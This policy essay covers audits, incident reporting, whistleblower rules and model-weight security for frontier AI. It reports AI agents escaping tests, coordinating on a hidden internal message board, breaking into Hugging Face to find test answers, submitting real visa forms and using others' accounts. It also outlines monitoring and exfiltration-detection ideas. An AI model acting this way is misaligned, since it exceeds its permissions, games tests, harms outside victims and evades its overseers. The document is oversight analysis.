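Listed companies already hire private firms to check their accounts, and those firms see secrets that would be valuable to competitors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar system for AI, in which private auditors check developers while the state sets standards and punishes negligence. They doubt that most governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with new models. They also worry about giving one institution all the power over AI, which is reasonable after CAISSI stopped publishing its test reports. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which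 could expect to win some of the auditing work.

The obvious weakness of using auditors is that the developer pays them. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can lose one without much harm, but there are only about five very large frontier developers, so an auditor that offends one of them loses about a fifth of the market for the biggest audits. A regulator could reduce the conflict by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a common fund. Economists tried this with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, and also added spot checks on the auditors' work. The auditors reported more honestly and the factories polluted less.

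Private audit firms can hire quickly and pay well, but most people who could audit a frontier developer could also work for one. An auditor who hopes for a job at Heron's developer next year may judge it leniently this year, so Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Trade secrets are easier to handle, because a few auditors can read the most sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board gets the full report, and the public gets a version without the secrets.

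A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add state control to this design. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, a new under secretary of commerce would license private verifiers, and each very large developer would have to retain one to assess its safeguards continuously, with access to unredacted material. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts the threshold for this group at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Large developers below that threshold would need only an annual independent audit. Licensing would keep out incompetent verifiers, but a developer could still hire the most lenient licensed one.

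### What Boeing's delegated checks missed

A check can fail badly when the company being checked has too much control over it, as has happened in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees carry out part of the safety certification of new aircraft on its behalf, partly because it lacks the staff and expertise to check everything itself. Governments also lack the staff and expertise to check everything in AI themselves.

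For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and allowed it to act at lower speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings led to two crashes that killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019.

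Brundage and colleagues conclude from the Boeing case that delegated checks create dangerous conflicts of interest and that auditors should examine the technology instead of relying on what the company tells them. The timing of Boeing's change matters just as much for AI. Boeing altered its system after officials had formed their view of an early version. Heron's developer might similarly give the model a new tool after the audit.

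Defenders of delegation reply that the failure led to reforms. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more say over which Boeing employees could act on its behalf, banned the company from pressuring them and required fuller disclosure of safety-critical software. Similarly, after auditors failed to expose the fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress created a public board to inspect audit firms and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audited.

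The reply is a good reason to keep and improve outside checks, but the reforms came after the damage and did not solve everything. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the plane without the bolts meant to hold it. Auditors also missed the fraud at the German payments company Wirecard, which collapsed in 2020. AI developers can adopt the reformed rules without having an accident first, though they would be unwise to copy the delegation that Boeing had before 2018.

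### An industry body under state supervision

American stockbrokers police one another through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that its members fund. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules. A firm that trades for the public generally has to join. FINRA can demand a member's records, fine it or expel it, and expulsion usually puts the firm out of business.

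The Super Intelligence Force may try something similar. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the force's head, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the arrangement well.

Such a body could pay industry salaries out of its members' fees, which would ease the shortage of skilled people, and revise a technical standard much faster than Congress can amend a law. But FINRA can expel one of its roughly 3,000 member firms without much trouble, while a frontier AI body with six members would depend heavily on each of them. Its members might also agree on rules that suit them all, such as a low standard of testing or paperwork that a new competitor could not afford. In *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, Steinbock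 (2026) asks who will police the companies under the self-policing promised in the Accord. A real supervisor with the SEC's powers would be part of the answer.

Trade secrets are a bigger problem here than in the other designs. Heron's developer would have to show an unreleased model to an organisation that its rivals help to run. The body could employ its own examiners and forbid them to share what they learn, but developers would probably still withhold some information. Board members from outside the industry might help. The Force has promised to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to the Associated Press, and could recruit some from among them.

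Congress would also have to make membership compulsory. Otherwise a company could leave as soon as the body became strict.

### Research centres that the government pays

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director both sets the order's threshold and decides which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the process able to catch a mistake. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for government use.

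The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not need developers' money and have no stake in the result. But their main customer is the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so a centre might hesitate to say that an NSA test is wrong.

This design does well on skills and secrecy, at least for cyber risks, because the centres already have technical staff, secure buildings and working relationships with the agencies involved. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and expense but considers both manageable. The added time could be a problem, because every day spent handing a model over would come out of the government's 30 days. The design also wouldn't give the centres any power over a developer that refused to take part.

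### Examiners inside the company

Federal regulators keep permanent teams of examiners at the largest American banks, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work at every nuclear power plant. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which is unsigned, proposes doing the same at the most advanced AI developers. Federal examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while the company was still building the model. They would deal only with national security, not with business decisions or content moderation.

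The plan would also give the examiners a common hazard scale. The US Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, and laboratories that handle germs work at one of four biosafety levels, each with its own precautions. For AI, federal agencies would have six months to publish levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards each level requires. Heron might be assigned a low level if it gave a would-be poisoner no more help than a textbook, and a high one if it could guide a beginner through the whole process.

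A common scale would fill a gap in all the other designs. Without one, an auditor can confirm that a developer follows its own framework but has no agreed standard for judging whether the framework is strict enough. The comparison with germs is imperfect because a laboratory knows it is handling Ebola before it opens the container, whereas a developer has to test Heron to learn how dangerous it is. A new tool could also suddenly move Heron up a level. Six months is very little time for several agencies to agree on a scale, so the first version would probably need frequent correction.

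Resident examiners can work faster because they don't have to start from nothing when a model is ready. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) imagines a developer called Unicorn that notifies the government 45 days before using a new model internally. By then, the examiners on site have known about the model for months. A separate team from a national laboratory then comes to test it. Each member specialises in one danger and tests for it at every developer, so they can notice when one company's safeguards fall behind the rest.

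Specialists who move between companies are also less likely to become too friendly with any of them. Resident examiners work alongside the people they oversee and may come to see things their way, so nuclear regulators move inspectors to new sites after some years. Being on site also doesn't guarantee that examiners will act. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve admitted that its supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. AI examiners would need the power to order a repair or hold up a release so that they could act on the problems they find.

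Developers would worry about letting dozens of officials see their most valuable secrets. The legal protection is strong, since federal employees can go to prison for leaking trade secrets, but every extra person with access is another target for spies.

Finding the examiners would be difficult, though few would be needed. If each of the five largest developers needed a team of 20, at $500,000 per person per year, the total cost would be $50 million a year. That is five times CAISSI's allocation but less than seven hours' revenue for Heron's developer, so a compulsory fee on developers could easily cover it. Since the law would set the fee and the government would choose the examiners, a developer could not punish a critical examiner by taking its business elsewhere.

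### Whether private auditors or state examiners should come first

In September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent, in a letter that ARI published. Supporters of outside checks disagree more about who should do them at first. ARI's August 2026 blueprint would start with government examiners and add accredited private verifiers only once the market for them is strong enough to resist capture by the developers. Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do most of the work from the start, under public supervision.

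For the largest developers, ARI's order seems better. Auditors with only about five customers will not quickly become independent of them, and the government can afford a hundred federal examiners. The best argument against it is that an administration that wants to hide a bad result can silence its own employees more easily than it can silence a private firm with a reputation to protect. Congress could make that harder by requiring the examiners to send it their findings directly and by letting a licensed auditor inspect the same records.

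## How does a government learn that something has gone wrong?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Governments learned about it from victims, reporters and the developers. Better audits might have caught some of the weaknesses beforehand, but governments also need to hear about failures quickly so that they can warn other possible victims.

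### The break-ins of 2026

Nobody passed on an early sign of the largest break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates this sign to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal system. The agents were supposed to work separately, but the notes grew into an improvised message board. In late May an internal team saw some of this activity and noticed that agents had reached the internet against the rules. When the same system had an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not know how significant the message board was. They had the system repaired, and the hacking tests resumed.

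Within days, agents looking for the answers to a test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The company connected its agents to the attack the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs.

The two accounts of how OpenAI found out differ, but in both, the victim, Hugging Face, noticed first. California alleges in its lawsuit that Hugging Face told OpenAI, while OpenAI says in its timeline that it learned from its own alert.

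Early reports also understated the scale of the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two staff of the testing group METR and a third researcher. They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, not one or two as previously believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A government that received only the first report would have badly underestimated the attack, so a reporting system needs updates as well as a fast first notice.

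Other disclosures took longer. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the Australian and Google cases in the table below, and *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) gives the dates for Anthropic's visa applications.

| Developer | What its model reached | How long disclosure took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Five days after the victim's own announcement |
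| OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | A month after discovery, by email to a general public inbox |
| Google | Three companies, during an outside laboratory's test | Nearly two months before it told the public, after a reporter asked |
| Anthropic | The US State Department's online visa form | About two weeks after discovery, but more than four months after the first application |

Anthropic's case was the least harmful. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was meant to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and sent 20 incomplete applications, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic reported the episode itself. OpenAI later apologised to Australia and accepted that it should have shared early findings before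 finishing its investigation.

### What the law makes developers report

California already requires incident reports, and New York will from January 2027. The EU's AI Act also requires them, and guidance from the law firm DLA Piper (2025) gives the Act's definition of a serious incident.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Injury or death from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with model weights; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | Essentially the same | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
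| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, an authority such as the police | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What becomes public | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | Annual reports by a new office in the department | No duty to publish the reports |

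Illinois will also have a 72-hour deadline from January 2027, with the same definition as the other two states. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that three of the four categories in this definition require actual harm. For example, a thief could copy a model's weights, and the developer would not have to report it until someone got hurt. Hundreds of agents could escape from a test and take over another company's servers, and this would not fall under the loss of control category because nobody would be injured.

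The remaining category, a model that deceives its developer, comes closest to covering the Hugging Face attack. But a prosecutor would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The statute also excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

The European duty is broader but uncertain. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*,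 argue that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One fact in their favour is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, took part alongside the internal model that did most of the damage.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office judged the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic to be insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. The Office could open formal cases in December or January, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). It gained its enforcement powers less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

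A shorter reporting deadline would not make up for slow detection. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report late without breaking the law. If Heron's developer takes three months to notice an escape, officials would learn of it three months late even under a one-hour deadline.

Victims have reporting duties too. Under British and EU data protection law, an organisation generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data that puts people at risk. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) confirms that this applies even if no human carried out the attack. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that the victim may have to report before it knows whether it is dealing with criminals, a foreign state or a laboratory's test. A government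 can learn of an attack sooner this way than by waiting for the developer, but most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. A 2022 US law also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but it was designed for organisations such as hospitals and pipelines, and its detailed rules were still unfinished this autumn.

China requires operators of computer networks to report serious cyber incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. Most countries have much weaker reporting systems. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that at most seven (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

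### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

On 9 October 2026, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, President Trump's AI task force demanded that all AI companies immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Its leaders said this was "not optional."

This demand does not appear to rest on a legal duty. The statement cites no statute or penalty, and the only agreement it mentions, the one with the developers, is voluntary. It also doesn't define "incident", so a company could reasonably be unsure whether to report every test in which an agent opened a forbidden web page.

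Developers still have reasons to comply, since the government made Anthropic suspend two models in June. But officials who rely on fear of such orders will probably hear about incidents that are likely to become public anyway, and less often about those a company thinks it can keep secret.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force gave Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, the job of building a system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the system should give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

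The approach changed in November. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes a meeting at which the Force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The Force said that existing standards for taking action might discourage companies from sharing information. This is more promising than the October threat, but it is only advice to agencies, and a federal agency cannot stop a state attorney general or a victim from suing. The Justice Department's guidance of 3 December was less reassuring. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department disclaimed any role as a "general regulator" of AI but promised to prosecute misconduct, and that it expects companies to detect and fix problems quickly.

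### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell a government about a problem that the company has missed or would rather hide. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

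The protection is narrow. A member of the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' behaviour in late May would not have been covered if their job did not involve safety. Even a safety specialist might have struggled to argue that notes on an internal system showed a danger to more than 50 people. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly for reports of illegal conduct, and it was not obvious in May that anyone had broken a law.

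Confidentiality agreements can still stop employees from saying much of what they might want to say. SB 53 does not protect someone who takes a worrying test result to a newspaper or an outside scientist. A 2016 federal law lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected breach of the law. Neither law is well suited to reporting a danger that is legal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in 2025 to protect people who report AI security flaws and dangers, but Congress has not passed it.

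The EU gives wider protection. Its whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They cover contractors, former staff and, in some circumstances, people who go public. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. But most employees of the leading Western developers work in the United States, where these rules are of limited help.

The disclosures with the clearest results so far concerned employees' right to speak. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had required departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI dropped the requirement and released former employees from it. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for a right to warn the public.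 In July, others complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

These cases changed contracts and helped put the subject before legislators, but none gave a government early warning about a particular dangerous model. The closest case may be this September's New York Times report, published after the damage was done, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed staff concerns months before the break-ins.

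### Exchange among companies

Developers can warn one another faster than a government can write a rule. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and dangerous abilities in models. If Heron's developer finds a new type of jailbreak, it can tell the other members before criminals try it on their models.

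The agreement is voluntary and does not require the Forum to pass warnings to a government. Companies outside the Forum, including possible victims, may not be warned. A warning from OpenAI in late May about agents reaching the internet could have helped other developers check their own tests, but the people who saw the signs had not managed to alert the company's leaders.

Competition law limits what members can discuss. American and European law forbids rivals from coordinating prices or output, and companies that break American law can face criminal charges and may have to pay customers three times their losses. But telling a rival about a security flaw is fairly safe legally. US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to break the law, and a 2015 statute gave such exchanges an explicit exemption, though Congress let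 the exemption lapse for some weeks in 2025.

An agreement to act on the information is riskier. If Heron's developer and its rival agreed to delay their models until they had fixed a flaw, customers could complain that the companies had restricted supply. A court might accept the safety reason, but lawyers would probably advise against making the agreement. This uncertainty is part of the case for the antitrust waiver that Dario Amodei proposed in September. A waiver limited to safety incidents, with an official at the meetings, would be easier to defend than a general one, which companies could also use to keep out competitors.

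### Software flaws found by AI

AI models now find unknown flaws in other companies' software, sometimes by accident. OpenAI's agents did so during the July attack, and the company told the maker of the affected software so that it could make repairs. OpenAI (2026) also found a few cases where its models had used other people's accounts on outside services, and it promised to notify the services' owners.

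This works for one developer and one supplier, but less well if several models find thousands of flaws at once, because different finders report the same flaw and small software teams cannot tell which repairs are urgent. Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 therefore orders a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A clearinghouse can combine duplicate reports, rank the flaws by danger and warn users once a repair is ready.

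A central list of unrepaired flaws would also be very valuable to a thief. Companies have another reason for caution, because American agencies use some undisclosed flaws for spying, and officials follow an existing procedure to decide which ones to keep secret. A developer might hesitate to hand over its findings unless officials promised to pass all of them on for repair.

CISA would be well suited to the work because it already coordinates the disclosure of software flaws and keeps a public catalogue of those that attackers are using. But in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) found in November that CISA had been absent from public discussion of the Force. Experts told Geller that the Force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without CISA. The clearinghouse would depend on the same operators to install fixes.

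### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has a confidential system that collects reports of mistakes before they cause accidents. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about altitude, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing, but the warning had not gone beyond their own company. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

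When a pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report, NASA's analysts may call for details. They then remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the sender as proof of filing. If the FAA learns of a reported violation some other way, it normally waives the penalty as long as the person reported it to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA publishes the lessons in alerts, a monthly newsletter and a searchable database, so people who report can see that somebody uses what they send.

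AI has parts of this system. The summaries that California will publish from 2027 should provide some lessons, and the Force's November advice is a tentative step towards limited immunity. AI mainly lacks a neutral recipient for reports. The AI Office and New York's financial regulator can both penalise the companies that report to them, and the Force answers to the president. A research body with no enforcement powers could be a better recipient. The federally funded centres that Mingyan Liu wants to use as assessors are one possibility, and UK AISI could take the role in Britain.

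Anonymity is harder to carry over from aviation to AI. An unnamed pilot is one among hundreds of thousands, but a report about hundreds of agents in a very large training run could come from only a handful of companies. Published lessons would have to leave out more detail to hide their source, which would make them less useful. Individual engineers might be easier to protect than companies, especially if the recipient combined several reports before publishing anything.

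### Blame and help for attackers

Developers can fairly object that honesty has worked against them. The AI Office is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic after both volunteered information, and the nonprofits that sued five companies in November relied partly on incidents Anthropic had made public. Lawsuits and lost customers are a greater worry for developers than American criminal law, because the main hacking statute requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access.

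Suppose one of Heron's agents gets into a supplier's network. Reporting the incident would cost the developer $40 million. Keeping quiet would cost nothing unless someone else exposed it, in which case it would cost $60 million. Reporting is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure is above two in three. If limited immunity cut the cost of reporting to $10 million, that threshold would fall to one in six.

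Companies that report incidents promptly and completely should therefore be immune from regulatory penalties, but not from victims' claims for compensation. Otherwise a company that harmed a hospital could avoid compensating it by reporting the incident. The EU already takes a small step in this direction. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

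The worry about attackers justifies withholding technical details, but not hiding that an incident happened. Hugging Face's customers needed to know that someone had got in, not how to repeat it. A company can send officials a confidential report at once and publish a version after the repair. Waiting is also dangerous if other models can find the same flaw. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon.

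### What the reports can show

Reports from 2026 show that models from at least three leading developers have entered real systems without permission. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases, across all the major companies, of agents acting against their developers' intentions. The 2026 reports also show that a developer can overlook an incident for weeks, even when some of its staff have seen part of it.

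Incident reports cannot show how common incidents are or which developer is safest. Suppose two companies each have 50 incidents in a year. One monitors its agents well and catches 45, while the other catches 5. If both report everything they know, the company with better monitoring looks nine times as dangerous. A rise in reports from one year to the next could mean that models had got worse or that companies had started looking for incidents.

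METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the most serious. Regulators could ask how many test runs each company monitored and how it searched them, since ten escapes in a thousand runs would be much more worrying than ten in a million. An auditor could estimate what share of escapes a company misses by staging harmless ones and counting how many its monitors catch.

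## How can models be protected against theft and sabotage?

Reporting the theft of a model's weights does not recover them, so protection has to prevent the theft. Most of that protection depends on the developer's own computers, buildings and staff. A government can set the security standard and supply a few things that no company can get for itself.

### What a thief gains

Most safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. Heron's developer can filter conversations, close a criminal's account or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes the risk that a thief could also remove the safeguards trained into a model and distribute an unrestricted version. Government controls fail too, because officials cannot make a foreign intelligence service submit its stolen copy of Heron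 for testing.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Besides the weights, a thief needs the architecture, the model's basic design, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

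A criminal who stole Heron might sell it, a disgruntled employee might publish it, and a spy agency would probably keep quiet and use it to hack other targets. A hostile state could gain more from sabotage, such as secretly changing the model so that it writes insecure software for certain customers, than from having its own copy.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Developers and officials now mostly discuss weight security using a scale from the 2024 RAND report. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, then defined a security level (SL) to match each class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the class definitions.

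| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with less money but good access |
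| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as intercepting communications |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. The methods range from attacking outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. One requires only a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Strong protection against one method does nothing against another, so each of RAND's security levels requires a broad set of measures, including everything in the levels below it.

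RAND's first two security levels, SL1 and SL2, consist mostly of good ordinary practice. At SL3, a developer keeps the weights in a few places and tightly limits how staff can use them. At SL4, it builds critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software. At SL5, it cuts the weights off from every outside network, except where the model is serving customers. RAND also recommends more independent barriers at each level, in case some fail: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

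Even SL4 is expected to stop only "most" standard operations by states, and the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 such operations a year. If each attempt on Heron had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed is about 40%.

The experts agreed closely about the lower levels but hardly at all about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The measures in SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

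AI has also begun to blur the classes of attacker. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes how the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individual attackers has collapsed. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported a break-in by researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm. A lone attacker with a strong model may now be able to do some of the digital work that RAND expected of ten professionals. States keep their advantage in recruiting employees and tampering with chip shipments, which a model cannot yet do.

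### How well developers protect their weights

OpenAI and Anthropic have probably not reached SL4. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put both at or just below SL3. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, since outsiders cannot see most of a company's defences, but Anthropic had acknowledged similar limits in its security in its August risk report. That report puts sophisticated insiders and states using newly discovered software flaws "out of scope" for Anthropic's safeguards, and adds that no frontier developer meets the necessary standard.

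Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the few experts able to design new biological weapons, and for models that dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic declines to commit to this standard alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, because a developer that isolates its computers works more slowly than a rival that doesn't.

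Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though they noted other breaches at leading AI companies. Weights have leaked, however. In 2023 someone posted a Meta model online after the company had shared it with approved researchers, and in January 2024 Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. The lack of known thefts is weak evidence of safety, because skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never hears about the vast majority of major state attacks.

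Some recent security failures have been ordinary. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to use its models outside their assigned work. These models included Mythos Preview, then among its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the flaw had been exploitable for several weeks, though nobody took any model weights. An outsider alerted Anthropic, which contained the problem within 90 minutes.

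### Fewer people, and two at a time

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the model's weights. RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) also requires more than one person to approve sensitive access, and the two measures work much better together than either does alone.

If a hostile state could recruit one employee in every hundred, a group of 1,000 people able to copy Heron's weights would include about ten potential spies. If only 20 people could copy them, the chance that the group included at least one would be 18%. Under a two-person rule, the state would need two recruits among the 20, and the chance would drop to about 1.7%. The rule would barely help with the group of 1,000, which would almost certainly include at least two potential spies. The calculation for the two-person rule assumes that the second person reads each request before approving it and that nobody can approve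 a request with a stolen password.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have direct access to a model's weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Most researchers need to run and adjust a model but not download it, so a developer can avoid part of the problem with better software that lets them work without a copy of the weights.

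Staff vetting lowers the share of employees whom a spy could recruit. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services for jobs that involve watching its staff. Anthropic has also told investors that people using false identities apply to work there. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the Superintelligence Lab's building.

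Vetting works less well against a trusted employee who later falls into debt or grows angry with the company. It also tends to focus on junior staff and contractors. Anthropic's policy is stricter and recommends that, for the most powerful models, controls apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

### Encrypted processing

A computer normally encrypts a file on its disk but decrypts it for use, so Heron's weights sit in readable form in memory while the model answers a question. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected part of the processor. The processor must prove which software it is running before it receives the decryption key. An administrator at a cloud company, or a hacker who had taken over the machine, would see only encrypted data.

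Protecting a model's weights matters most when the model is serving customers. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in a chip's memory, explains that developers tend to train models on purpose-built clusters they control closely, but serve customers from rented chips and shared data centres in many places. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

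Encryption cannot stop an approved program from sending the weights out. Developers may also need to replace their encryption sooner than they expected. On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Attackers now have reason to steal those discoveries as well as the weights.

### Slowing down the copying

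For a thief, the one drawback of weights is their size. If Heron has one trillion parameters stored at one byte each, the file is about a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. A connection of ten gigabits a second could send that out in 13 minutes. If the hardware around the weights limits outgoing data to 100 gigabytes a day, copying the file takes ten days.

The delay gives the developer time to notice the leak. Without the cap, the thief would probably finish before anyone looked. If the developer's monitors have a 30% chance of spotting the leak on any given day, they have a 97% chance of spotting it within ten days.

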